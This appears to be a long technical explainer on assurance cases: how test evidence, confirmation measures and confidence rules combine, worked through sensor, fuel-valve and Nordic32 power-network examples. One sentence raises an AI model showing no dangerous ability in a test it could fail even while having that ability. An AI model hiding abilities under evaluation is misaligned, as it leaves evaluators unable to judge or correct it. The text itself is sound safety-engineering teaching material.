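| A review of the requirements | Engineers reviewed the requirements by an agreed method. | The requirements correctly describe what the system should do. |

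The second row depends on the statistics of failure-free testing, and the third on how well reviewers notice mistakes. For critical aircraft software, the coverage in the first row is modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a program should close the fuel valve if the temperature is high and either the pressure is high or an operator has pressed the stop button. This decision has three conditions, and four tests are enough to show that each can change the outcome by itself:

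| Test | Temperature high? | Pressure high? | Button pressed? | Valve should close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in temperature, tests 1 and 3 only in pressure, and tests 3 and 4 only in the button. Branch coverage, a weaker measure, requires only that the decision come out both ways, so the first two tests would satisfy it. A program with "pressed" and "not pressed" swapped would pass both but fail the third.

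The measured claim should be almost impossible to doubt once a reviewer has seen the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby normally treat it as certain, because it only reports what the evidence is. If the claim needs a real argument, they suggest the case's author has introduced the evidence too early and should add a subargument.

Most of the doubt is then in the substitution, which has its own side-claim. For unreachable code, the side-claim might be that the engineers measured coverage on the executable object code, the instructions that the computer runs, and not on the source code. A compiler can add instructions that are not in the source. If the engineers measured the source code, their coverage figure may be accurate, but the side-claim is false and the substitution fails. An author who went straight from the test results to "no unreachable code" could easily miss this.

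### Where the evidence came from

The side-claim of the evidence incorporation block is mainly about provenance, meaning where the evidence came from and how people produced it. For test results, the side-claim has to cover at least five things.

| What the side-claim covers | What it must establish | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The item tested | The engineers tested the real software. | They tested a special build with extra checks that the delivered program lacks. |
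| The test oracle | The means of judging each output is trustworthy. | The oracle accepts a valve that closes too late. |
| The tools | The test equipment and the coverage analyser work correctly. | The analyser counts lines that never ran. |
| The procedure | The method of choosing and running tests is sound, and the engineers followed it. | A tester skipped the slowest tests. |
| The versions | The tests used the versions of the software and requirements that the case describes. | Programmers changed the software after the tests. |

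Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to keep all this information in one package with the results. The engineers can seal the package with a cryptographic checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone alters the contents, the code will almost certainly no longer match. Engineers can use the checksum to detect later changes, but not to tell whether the results came from the right version of the software.

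### How much the evidence adds

Provenance makes evidence trustworthy, but the evidence may still have little bearing on the useful claim. P(C) is the probability that a person gives a claim C before seeing the evidence E for it, and P(C | E) is the probability afterwards.

A high P(C | E), the probability of the claim given the evidence, is not enough to show that the evidence supports the claim. Suppose 1% of the temperature sensors a factory makes are faulty. Before a sensor is tested, the probability that it works is 99%. If an inspector then checks it with a broken tester that shows a green light for every sensor, the probability is still 99%, because the light is green whether or not the sensor works.

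The weight of evidence is the difference that the evidence makes to the claim, or how well it separates the claim from its opposite. Philosophers have proposed many ways to calculate it, called confirmation measures. The economist John Maynard Keynes published one in 1921, which compares the probability of the claim before and after:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

I. J. Good's measure comes from his codebreaking work with Alan Turing during the Second World War. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The symbol ¬C means "not C":

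Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a third measure in 1952, using the same two probabilities:

KO(C, E) = [P(E | C) − P(E | ¬C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | ¬C)]

All three measures are positive if the evidence supports the claim, zero if it is irrelevant and negative if it counts against the claim. With logarithms to base 10, a value of 1 on Keynes's or Good's measure corresponds to a ratio of ten. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure lies between −1 and 1.

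### Ten times likelier, but only 9% probable

Suppose the factory buys a better tester. It never misses a faulty sensor, but it also gives a false alarm for 10% of the good ones. Of 1,000 sensors, 10 are faulty and all 10 set off the alarm. Of the 990 good sensors, 99 set it off too. The alarm therefore sounds for 109 sensors, of which 10 are faulty, so the probability that a sensor is faulty if it sets off the alarm is 10/109, or about 9%.

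The alarm is still strong evidence of a fault. It is certain if the sensor is faulty and has a 10% probability if the sensor is good, so it is ten times more likely with a fault than without one. Good's measure is exactly 1, Keynes's is 0.96, and Kemeny and Oppenheim's is 0.82.

The factor of ten measures how well the tester separates faulty sensors from good ones, which is what a buyer needs to know. It would be the same in a factory where 30% of the sensors were faulty, although an alarm there would make a fault 81% probable. To decide what to believe about this sensor, the inspector needs the probability that it is faulty. At 9%, reporting the sensor as faulty would be wrong, but testing it again would be sensible.

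Bloomfield and Rushby first use a confirmation measure to judge whether evidence has enough weight to enter the argument, then use P(C | E) to express their confidence in the claim. Weight alone would be a poor test for accepting a claim, since a rule that accepted any claim with a Good measure of at least 1 would accept "this sensor is faulty", which is probably false. They also require that no remaining doubt could change the decision, which should prevent this.

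Whether a second test helps depends on why the first one gave a false alarm. For two items of evidence, E₁ and E₂, Bloomfield and Rushby derive this relationship:

P(C | E₁ ∧ E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C ∧ E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the second item raises the probability of the claim. The right side is large when the second item would be surprising given only the first, but not if the claim is also true. If a good sensor that sets off the alarm once always does so again, a second alarm is certain after the first, so the right side is 1 and the probability stays at 9%. If a different tester has the same error rates but errs independently, the probability of its alarm after the first is only 18%. When it sounds, the probability of a fault rises by a factor of about 5.5, to 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise an author who already has many successful tests to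 look for a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, before running more tests of the same kind.

### Asking what the evidence would look like if the claim were false

Good's measure and Kemeny and Oppenheim's are useful even without numbers, because they make people consider the counterclaim, the statement that the claim is false. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an author wants to show that a test oracle is sound, and the evidence is that engineers checked it extensively against the previous version of the system. The requirements have changed a little since then, and those checks didn't test how the oracle handles the changes. The oracle would probably have passed them whether or not it is sound now, so Bloomfield and Rushby put Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure at zero unless the engineers know more about the oracle and the requirements.

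Zero may be slightly too low, because a very bad oracle would probably have failed the old checks too. But the most likely mistakes are in the parts that changed, and the old checks could not have found those. The same question arises when an AI model shows no dangerous ability in a test it might have failed even with that ability.

Evidence can also count against a claim it seems to support. Good imagined two worlds, each with a million birds that are not ravens. The first also has 100 ravens, all black. The second has 1,000 black ravens and a white one. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in picks a bird at random and finds that it is a black raven. This is about ten times likelier in the second world, so it is evidence against the claim that all ravens in their world are black. Similarly, people would expect testers to find and fix many faults in a program that had many to begin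 with, so a long list of fixed faults may be less reassuring than it looks.

A successful test is much weaker evidence when the oracle is unreliable. Bloomfield and Rushby built a small statistical model of software testing, with invented probabilities, in which the oracle was often wrong. A correct system passed its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one passed 33% of the time, so a pass was only about three times as likely for a correct system. They then added a check, before testing began, that the specification was clear enough to test against. This made a good oracle more likely and cut an incorrect system's chance of passing to 13%, so a pass became about seven and a half times as likely for a correct system. The exact figures mean little, but the model shows how work on the specification can make the same test result more convincing.

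### Wald and the missing planes

Even accurate data can mislead if the author words the measured claim badly. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians in New York where to add armour to its planes. Bloomfield and Rushby give these figures for damaged planes that had returned from combat:

| Section of plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
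| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Rest of plane | 1.80 |

Abraham Wald's wartime report explained his method with hypothetical data, so these figures may not be real counts. Of the three named sections, the fuselage has the most holes. An author might write the measured claim "The fuselage is the part of the plane with the heaviest damage" and then the useful claim "Armour on the fuselage will do most to help planes survive."

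The first claim is about damage and the second is about survival, so the author needs to justify the step from one to the other. Trying to do so reveals that the measured claim covers planes that the evidence does not, because nobody had counted the holes in planes that enemy fire had brought down. Mathematicians call this survivorship bias, as the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* explains.

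In Bloomfield and Rushby's revised measured claim, the fuselage is the part that can survive the heaviest damage. That claim leads easily to Wald's advice to put armour where the returning planes had no holes. On these figures, that means the engines, which had the fewest holes because planes with heavy engine damage had crashed and were not counted.

Their new wording is better, but it already includes an interpretation of the data. A stricter measured claim would be "Among the planes that returned, the engines had fewer holes per square foot than any other section." The substitution to a claim about armour would need a side-claim that enemy fire hit every section about equally often. If gunners rarely hit the engines, the engines would have few holes whether or not planes could survive engine damage. Wald's conclusion is convincing because it was so difficult to aim at a particular part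 of a moving plane, and a reviewer can question that reason only once somebody has stated it.

### Claims with more than one part

Evidence can strongly support a compound claim without supporting one of its parts. Suppose someone draws a card from an ordinary pack and reports only that it is an ace. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, a factor of 13, or 1.11 on Keynes's measure. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red is 1 in 2 both before and after the report, so the measure for that claim is zero.

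"The ace of hearts" combines two claims, that the card is an ace and that it is a heart. The report establishes the first but does not change how likely the second is. If an author accepted the compound claim because of its high score, a later step could use the part about hearts as if somebody had checked it.

An assurance case could contain the same mistake in the claim "The program has no unreachable code and always responds in time." Good coverage results support the first half of this claim, which raises the probability of the whole. If the author accepts the whole claim on that basis, another engineer may rely on the response time, which nobody has measured. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require separate support for every part of a compound claim. The simplest way to do this is to split the claim by decomposition and find evidence for each half.

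### Are the probabilities only opinions?

The factory can measure its tester's false alarms by trying the tester on thousands of sensors. For the program, an expert has to estimate the probabilities, because nobody can count how often similar programs contain unreachable code after tests like these. Two experts could give the same evidence different weights.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the probabilities are subjective, but they don't think avoiding numbers solves the problem. They point out that during the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also admit that numbers can do harm. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers were seriously worried about the space shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

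They usually advise using the ideas behind the measures without calculating them. An assessor can ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false and answer "low", "medium" or "high". Experts can also choose from phrases such as "neutral" and "very confident", to which Bloomfield and Rushby assign probabilities of 50% and 99%. Varying these numbers shows whether a conclusion depends on an exact estimate.

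Numerical estimates from an expert can also be checked against each other. Bayes' theorem implies that P(C | E) / P(C) equals P(E | C) / P(E). Suppose an expert says the evidence raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. Asked separately, she gives the evidence a probability of 90% if the claim is true and 80% overall, a factor of only 1.125. At least one of her four answers must be wrong. This check detects inconsistent answers, but it does not detect excessive optimism when the answers are consistent with each other.

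Some psychologists doubt that people can make such judgements. In one experiment, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. Most thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because anyone who is both is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a more recent explanation, that people were judging which claim the description supported more. On this view, people naturally weigh evidence, even when asked for a probability.

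If so, assessors still have to guard against that instinct. The description of Linda gives no reason to think she works in a bank, so Bloomfield and Rushby would not accept the compound claim about her in an assurance case, just as they would not accept the ace of hearts.

### When the measures disagree

A different objection is that the measures can rank the same evidence in different orders. Compare the sensor alarm with evidence that raises the probability of some other claim from 50% to 99%:

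| Change in the probability of the claim | Keynes | Good | Kemeny and Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 9% (the sensor alarm) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| From 50% to 99% | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.98 |

The alarm ranks higher on Keynes's measure and lower on the other two. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the measures are likely to agree when evidence is strong, as assurance requires. They also see some value in having several measures, because each requires assessors to make a different judgement.

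The first reply does not work well for Keynes's measure. A probability cannot rise above 100%, so a claim that starts at 50% can at most double, which limits its score to 0.30 however good the evidence is. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an expert moves from neutral (50%) to confident (90%), and they call the score of 0.26 "rather lukewarm", although it is close to the maximum of 0.30. Good's measure gives the same change a score of 0.95, which corresponds to a factor of nine.

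Bloomfield and Rushby prefer measures that depend only on P(C) and P(C | E) and increase with P(C | E). For a single claim, P(C) is fixed, so all such measures rank the available evidence in the same order. An author choosing between two tests for the same claim can use any of these measures.

The order can change only between claims that started with different probabilities. This becomes a problem if a reviewer sets one pass mark for a whole case. With a pass mark of 0.5 on Keynes's measure, a claim that started with a probability above 32% could not pass, however strong the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against treating any score as a rigid criterion, but a reviewer who wants a common pass mark would do better with Good's measure, which has no upper limit.

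## Calculation and proof, and how doubt carries through a case

In a calculation step, the author computes a value in the parent claim from values in the subclaims, or proves the parent claim from the subclaims. The side-claim states when the formula or proof applies, and the author normally cites a theory to justify it.

Rushby's example is the average time a computer takes to retrieve data. Suppose the cache takes 2 nanoseconds, the main memory takes 100, and the data are in the cache 95% of the time. The average is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100, or 6.9 nanoseconds. This formula assumes the computer searches both places at once. If it searches the main memory only after failing to find the data in the cache, each slow retrieval takes 102 nanoseconds and the average is 7.0. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so a reviewer has to check the side-claim to learn which formula fits the computer.

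### When every test passes

Engineers can support a numerical limit on failures even if they never see a failure. Suppose a program has to close a fuel valve whenever a vessel overheats. Each overheating is a demand on the program, and the parent claim is that the program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands.

If the program fails on each demand with probability p, it passes one test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the limit p at confidence c, engineers need enough tests that a program at the limit would rarely pass them all:

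(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c

For p = 0.001 and c = 99%, n must be at least 4,603. A program that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands or more would pass this many tests at most 1% of the time. Lowering p to 0.0001 takes about ten times as many tests (46,050), but raising the confidence to 99.9% with p still at 0.001 takes only about 50% more (6,905). If the program fails a test and programmers repair the fault, the earlier successes came from a different program, so it is safest to restart the count.

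The 99% measures how rarely bad programs pass the tests, not the probability that this program meets the limit. Suppose that of 1,000 similar programs, 10 never fail and 990 fail on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands. All 10 good programs pass the tests, but so do about 10 of the others, so a program that passes has only an even chance of being good.

### What "independent" and "realistic" leave out

The formula also relies on many assumptions about the tests. Each row of this table describes a way 4,603 successful tests could be misleading.

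| What the side-claim must establish | How it could be false | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are independent. | Engineers made about 100 variations on each of 46 recorded incidents, and the variations make no difference to the program. | There are really only 46 tests, which support a limit of about 1 in 10. |
| The tests resemble real demands. | A tenth of real demands involve very rapid overheating, which the tests omit, and the program misses half of these. | The program fails on 1 in 20 real demands. |
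| The test oracle notices every failure. | The oracle misses half of them. | Engineers need about 9,200 tests. |
| The program's history does not matter. | Engineers restart it before each test, but in the plant it runs for months and gradually fills its memory. | The tests reveal nothing about failures after a long run. |

HARMONICS, a European research project on nuclear control software, published a case that sets out such assumptions. The project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, describes how it combined statistical testing with formal methods and tried them in case studies. One case study was the Stepwise Shutdown System, which *Design, implementation and V&V of a stepwise shutdown system* (2013) presents as an illustrative public example.

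The part Rushby reproduces begins with the claim that the doubts from the assumptions behind statistical testing are far below a limit, k. This claim is divided into four subclaims: the model of how people use the system is realistic, the system under test is equivalent to the real one, the testing environment is adequate, and interactions between the assumptions have been taken into account.

Another step divides the model of use into the test cases and how often engineers submit them. The test cases must be realistic and statistically representative, and their frequency must not affect the result. Engineers may run in a week as many demands as a plant would produce in centuries, so a program that needs a minute to recover after each demand could behave differently in testing than in the plant.

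Another claim is that the oracle fails only in ways that reveal the failure. This matters because an oracle that silently accepts a late closure invalidates the count, whereas a crash only wastes time. HARMONICS describes this part of the case as a sketch whose remaining subclaims and side-claims still need evidence.

The case adds up the doubts from its assumptions, and its side-claim states that this is conservative. This shows why more testing eventually stops helping. Suppose engineers have a 1% doubt from the limited number of tests and a 5% doubt that the tests are realistic. Another 4,603 successful tests would cut the first doubt to about 0.01% but leave the second at 5%. To reduce the second doubt, they would do better to study how the plant is likely to overheat.

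### Proof and the real system

A formal proof can cover every possible input, so nobody has to ask whether the tests were typical. Rushby counts a proof that a computer has produced or checked as a form of calculation. Engineers might prove that the shutdown program signals the valve to close within one second of any reading above 500 degrees.

They have proved a statement about a mathematical model of the program, and the side-claim has to connect that statement to the plant in two places. The specification must be right, because if high pressure can burst the vessel at 490 degrees, the program can meet its specification and still let the vessel burst. The model must also match the real system. For example, the compiler has to translate the program correctly, and the sensor must not read 480 degrees when the temperature is 500.

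Engineers can use such methods on a design before it is built. In *Model-Based Analysis of a Stepwise Shutdown Logic*, Björkman, Frits and colleagues describe model checking, in which a tool automatically analyses a model of the design, as a promising way to verify modern nuclear control systems. People still have to choose the model and the properties to check.

Proof used to be too expensive for most software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. AI models that write machine-checkable proofs could make proof much cheaper. Suppose such a model proves that single-threaded test programs built from a software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

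A manufacturer that uses this library in a product could cite the proof, but would still have to argue that the product uses the library as the test programs do, runs it in a single thread and never gives it an input larger than the proof covers. The manufacturer would also need separate arguments about failures other than memory errors.

As proofs become easier to produce, reviewers can spend less time on whether a proof is correct and more on whether it establishes anything useful. For example, a program that never closes the valve satisfies the specification "whenever the valve closes, it closes within one second of the alarm". A proof checker would accept a proof of this, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

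### Probability in a claim and confidence in a claim

An assessor might be 95% confident that the claim "The program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands" is true. The failure probability describes the program, while the 95% describes what the assessor knows. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first kind of assessment internal and the second external. An internal probability is part of the argument, so the author has to derive it by citing a theory such as the statistics of testing. An external assessment is a judgement about a finished argument, whose claims may contain no numbers.

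Sometimes an assessor needs both. Suppose they have confidence c that a program contains no critical faults, and a faulty program would fail on each demand with probability q. In Bloomfield and Rushby's simplified model, the probability of failure on a demand is:

(1 − c) × q

They suggest that early nuclear regulators in effect set c to zero and relied on testing alone. Showing a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence would then take the 4,603 tests. If the regulators had accepted 90% confidence that the program had no critical faults, it would have been enough to show that q was below 1 in 100, which takes 459 tests.

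The saving is large, but the result is an average over two possibilities. Either the program has no critical faults and never fails critically, or it has some and may fail on nearly 1 in 100 demands. People living near the plant may reasonably care more about the second possibility than about the average.

The same model helps to explain how regulators can approve aircraft without testing them for a billion hours. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, they start with confidence that the system contains few or no critical faults. The probability that it survives n demands is:

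c + (1 − c) × (1 − q)ⁿ

If c is 90%, this never falls below 90%, however large n is. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo showed that, even under the worst assumptions about q, the probability is well above 90% once the system has survived more than a tenth of the n demands. A thousand test flights would therefore support nearly nine thousand more. That is far short of the 100 million or more flights that a successful type of aircraft may make, but it could cover the first months of a small fleet. Those flights would then support a longer period with more aircraft.

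This reasoning requires about 90% confidence before the system enters service. An assurance case is supposed to provide that confidence, so the assessor needs a way to derive confidence in the top claim from confidence in the evidence.

### The product and sum-of-doubts rules

Bloomfield and Rushby first proposed two rules that work for all five blocks. Both start from the demand for deductive steps. If the side-claim W and the subclaims S₁ to Sₙ together imply the parent claim C, then C is at least as probable as the statement that all of them are true. If they are independent, that probability is their product:

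conf(C) ≥ conf(W) × conf(S₁) × … × conf(Sₙ)

The other rule uses doubt, which is 1 minus confidence. C can be false only if at least one of the premises is false, and the probability of this is at most the sum of their separate doubts:

doubt(C) ≤ doubt(W) + doubt(S₁) + … + doubt(Sₙ)

Concretion and substitution have one subclaim, while decomposition and calculation usually have several. Evidence incorporation uses the probability of the claim given the evidence in place of confidence in a subclaim.

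The sum-of-doubts rule does not assume that claims are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby also defended using the product rule for dependent claims, arguing that assessors judge each claim on the assumption that the others are true. If an assessor does not make that assumption, the rule can give the wrong answer. Suppose two subclaims each have 90% confidence and the side-claim is certain. The product rule gives 81% and the sum-of-doubts rule gives 80%. If the only thing that could make either subclaim false is an operating system bug that would make both false, the right answer is 90%. This is higher than both results, although Bloomfield and Rushby expected good estimates to lie between them.

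### From 0.99 to 0.07

Take a step with three subclaims and a side-claim, each at 0.99. The product is 0.96. Now use four such steps to support the three subclaims and the side-claim of a step above, and repeat the pattern twice more:

| Levels of steps | Claims at the bottom | Confidence by the product rule | Confidence by the sum-of-doubts rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
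| 3 | 64 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.07 | 0 |

These are Bloomfield and Rushby's figures, which they rounded at each level. Without the rounding, the last two products are 0.53 and 0.08.

Putting all 256 claims under a single step would give the same result as spreading them over several levels, because both rules use only the confidence in the bottom-level claims. The calculation does show that a large case probably contains a mistake. If 256 independent claims each have a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 92%. To be 90% confident that all of them are true, an assessor would need to be about 99.96% confident in each.

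The calculation does not show that the top claim is probably false. A false claim might be trivial, such as one that gives the wrong day for a review. Even a real fault in a program may do no harm. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an aircraft's control system recalculates its commands many times a second, so it can often correct a brief error, and that backup systems mask other errors. An aircraft may therefore be much safer than these rules suggest.

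The rules also penalise extra evidence. If an author adds an independent check that supports an existing claim, the rules count it as one more thing that could be wrong.

They can still help an assessor compare ways of saving effort on a less critical system. Rushby considers ten claims, each at 0.99, whose product is about 0.90. Lowering one claim to 0.5 reduces the product to 0.46, whereas lowering all ten to 0.95 reduces it only to 0.60. He suggests weakening the evidence slightly throughout a case rather than severely in one place, though he acknowledges that some claims may matter more than others.

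### Different rules for different steps

By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use. They now ask how the subclaims of a step are related. Their example has three subclaims with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and the side-claim is left out:

| How the subclaims are related | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they depend on each other. | Add the doubts. | 0.55 |
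| All must be true, and they are independent. | Multiply the confidences. | 0.61 |
| Each deals with an equal and separate share of the concerns about the parent claim. | Take the average. | 0.85 |
| One removes every concern that the others remove. | Take the highest. | 0.90 |
| Each removes concerns about the whole parent claim, independently of the others. | Multiply the doubts. | 0.997 |

The same three numbers can thus give a result anywhere from little better than a coin toss to near certainty. The product rule still holds when each subclaim assumes that the previous one succeeded. In the case about withdrawing a dangerous AI function within a week, the assessors assigned confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% to the subclaims about detection, revision and removal. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the product, 22%, exact because staff can revise the safety case only after they detect an attack.

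An author who uses both testing and static analysis to show that a program has no unreachable code can multiply the doubts left by each. If testing gives 95% confidence and the analysis gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent. At 90%, this gives a final confidence of 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% for testing alone. That cannot be right, because the tests would be no worse if the analysis turned out to repeat them. Multiplying in this way assumes that if the side-claim is false, no support remains. If testing would still give 95%, the combined confidence should be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

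### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway tested 12 published methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other, and most of the others used theories of evidence that separate disbelief from ignorance. They changed the numbers or the structure in the inventors' own examples and found that every method could produce an implausible result.

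In one example, a system's safety depends on two hazards and on the list of hazards being complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A team would therefore be nearly as confident in the system's safety even if it had almost certainly missed a hazard.

Other examples involve averages. If 19 subclaims have 99% confidence and one has 1%, the average is still 94%. The way an author divides the subclaims can also affect the average. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but replacing the first with ten smaller ones at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%.

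Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods go wrong because they use a single calculation to assess both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, assessors deal with the defeaters and check that the argument is sound before they calculate confidence. They would reject a subclaim at 1%, or a list of hazards at 0.01%, before any averaging. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule also gives more sensible results for the hazard example, 89.9% with the good list and 0.009% with the bad one.

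This reply is convincing for the extreme cases but weaker for a subclaim that assessors accept with some hesitation. If 19 subclaims have 99% confidence and the last has 70%, the average is 97.6%, which hides the subclaim that most needs attention. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the calculation to expose weak claims like this, but it does so only if someone looks at the separate figures as well as the overall figure.

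They call the example of the ten smaller subclaims contrived, because real subclaims usually follow natural divisions and each part of a divided test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. Their weighted average addresses the problem more directly, since the result stays at 72.5% if the ten parts share the weight of the original subclaim. But the assessor still has to choose the weights, and a company that wants approval has a reason to give the weakest subclaim a small weight.

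### Recording ignorance as well as doubt

A single probability cannot distinguish conflicting evidence from no evidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* uses Subjective Logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three add up to 1. With r favourable observations, s unfavourable ones and the usual starting weight of 2, they are:

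- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

An assessor with no observations has an uncertainty of 1. For an assessor with 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable observations, belief and disbelief are each 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. If forced to give a single probability, both might say 50%, but the first should collect evidence and the second should find out why the evidence conflicts.

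The method is compositional, meaning the assessor calculates confidence one step at a time by rules that match the structure of the argument. When subclaims concern different things, the assessor combines them with "and" or "or". When they separately support the same claim, the assessor merges them, using one rule if they are independent and another if they are not. This resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction between subclaims that must all be true and subclaims that remove doubts in different ways.

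Each step also needs two opinions about the inference, one on how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true and one on how far to believe it if the premise is false. The second opinion would correct the calculation for unreachable code, because the assessor could record that testing still gives 95% confidence if the two methods are not diverse. However, the assessor must make more judgements at every step, often about situations nobody has observed.

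Bloomfield and Rushby consider Subjective Logic a poor fit for Assurance 2.0, because their assessors use defeaters to settle disbelief before calculating anything. Their objection applies to a finished case, but people still writing one may find it useful to know whether a low figure comes from evidence against a claim or from missing evidence.

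## A power-network case built from the blocks

In 2015, Netkachova and colleagues published a small case built from the blocks as part of their study of a power network under cyber-attack. The case uses every block except calculation to connect a top claim about reliability to simulation results. They call it a fragment of a case and use it to demonstrate their approach, not to get a network approved.

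The network is Nordic32, a reference design that researchers use to study power transmission. Its 32 substations connect 19 generators and 19 loads through transmission lines. A load is the group of consumers that a substation supplies. Each substation has devices that can connect or disconnect a generator, a load or a line, and a firewall meant to keep intruders away from those devices.

### From the top claim to the simulation

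These are the main steps, lightly reworded:

| Block | Claim | Support | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Nordic32 has the critical reliability properties. | It has them under specific design-basis attacks. | The design-basis attacks adequately characterise the possible attacks. |
| Substitution | Nordic32 has these properties under the design-basis attacks. | The model of Nordic32 has them under simulated attacks. | The model in its simulated environment is equivalent to Nordic32 operating in real life. |
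| Decomposition | The model has these properties under simulated attacks. | The lost power does not exceed 20% of nominal capacity, and individual consumers have 99% availability. | The critical properties are system power and availability to consumers. |
| Evidence incorporation (twice) | The model stays within each of the two limits. | Simulation results | None |

Design-basis attacks are the attacks a system has to withstand. The team simulated them because nobody would test them on a working power network.

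The team set the availability limit for individual consumers because average availability can be high even when a few consumers are badly served. If 18 of the 19 loads always had power and the last had none for 69 days a year, average availability would still be 99%.

Both limits are somewhat vague. The network's nominal supply is 10,940 megawatts, so the first limit allows a loss of about 2,190 megawatts, but it is unclear from the claim whether this applies at every moment or on average. A network that lost 30% of its power for an hour would break the limit if it applies at every moment, but would easily meet it if it applies on average. The second limit would allow a single 36-day blackout if engineers measured it over ten years.

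The simulation contains more than 1,500 state machines, most of which represent components that can fail and recover at random. Each run covers ten years of operation, with roughly 4,000 to 32,000 events, and takes about five minutes because the software often has to recalculate how power flows through the network.

Each run produces only one possible history, so the team needed many runs. Netkachov, Popov and Salako (2014) found in *Quantification of the Impact of Cyber Attack in Critical Infrastructures* that about 500 runs kept the relative standard errors in their results below 10%. Running them one after another would take about 42 hours per scenario. An error close to 10% would be far too large to check a 99% limit, although the error in some results may have been much smaller.

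The case has no side-claim about the number of runs or their precision. *Quantitative Resilience Assessment of Critical Infrastructures using High-Performance Simulations* (Netkachov, 2023) later classed gathering simulation data as a calculation. A calculation block would have given the team an obvious place to state how many runs were enough.

### One way in, two kinds of damage

Netkachova and colleagues analysed only one type of attack, a cyber-attack through a substation's firewall. They refer readers to earlier work for the details.

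In the first of those studies, Netkachov and colleagues simulated an attacker who picks a substation and tries to break one of its firewall's rules. If the attacker succeeds, they switch off one generator, load or line and leave, unless an intrusion detection system detects the attack first. The network then tries to reconnect it. Attacks once a week or less hardly reduced the average supply below the maximum. Daily attacks reduced it noticeably, especially when the attacker chose the largest generators and loads.

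An attacker who gets through the same firewall can also mount a less visible attack by changing the threshold at which a line disconnects itself. Netkachov, Popov and Salako (2014) simulated this in *Model-based Evaluation of the Resilience of Critical Infrastructures under Cyber Attacks*, with the attacker setting the threshold to 110% of the power the line is carrying at the time. The change has no effect at first, but a failure elsewhere may later send more power through the line, which then disconnects even though it could have carried the extra power safely.

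When nobody inspected the thresholds, the average supply fell to between 5,000 and 8,000 megawatts, a loss of 27% to 54%. The case allows a loss of 20%. Operators would probably notice such losses and start inspecting, and inspections greatly reduced the damage in the simulation. Even with daily inspections, hidden attacks on random targets did more harm than attacks that switched off the largest generators and loads.

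Both attackers fit the case's description of an attack through a firewall, so the concretion is not precise enough. The network may stay within the 20% limit against only one of them. Netkachova and colleagues cite the study of hidden attacks, but their case doesn't mention inspections.

An assurance case could have a separate branch for each type of attack. A branch for hidden attacks would need a subclaim that operators inspect the thresholds often enough. The team could have tested that subclaim by simulating different inspection rates. Both simulated attackers change only one element per attack, so other branches could cover attackers who strike several substations at once.

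### Is the model equivalent to the network?

Netkachova and colleagues support the substitution's side-claim with a separate argument of six blocks, one more than the rest of the case contains.

The case first divides the claim of equivalence into two subclaims: all the models adequately represent reality, and the simulation platform is trustworthy. It then divides the first into three subclaims, one each about the model of the network, the model of how people use it, and the model of its environment, which includes the attacks.

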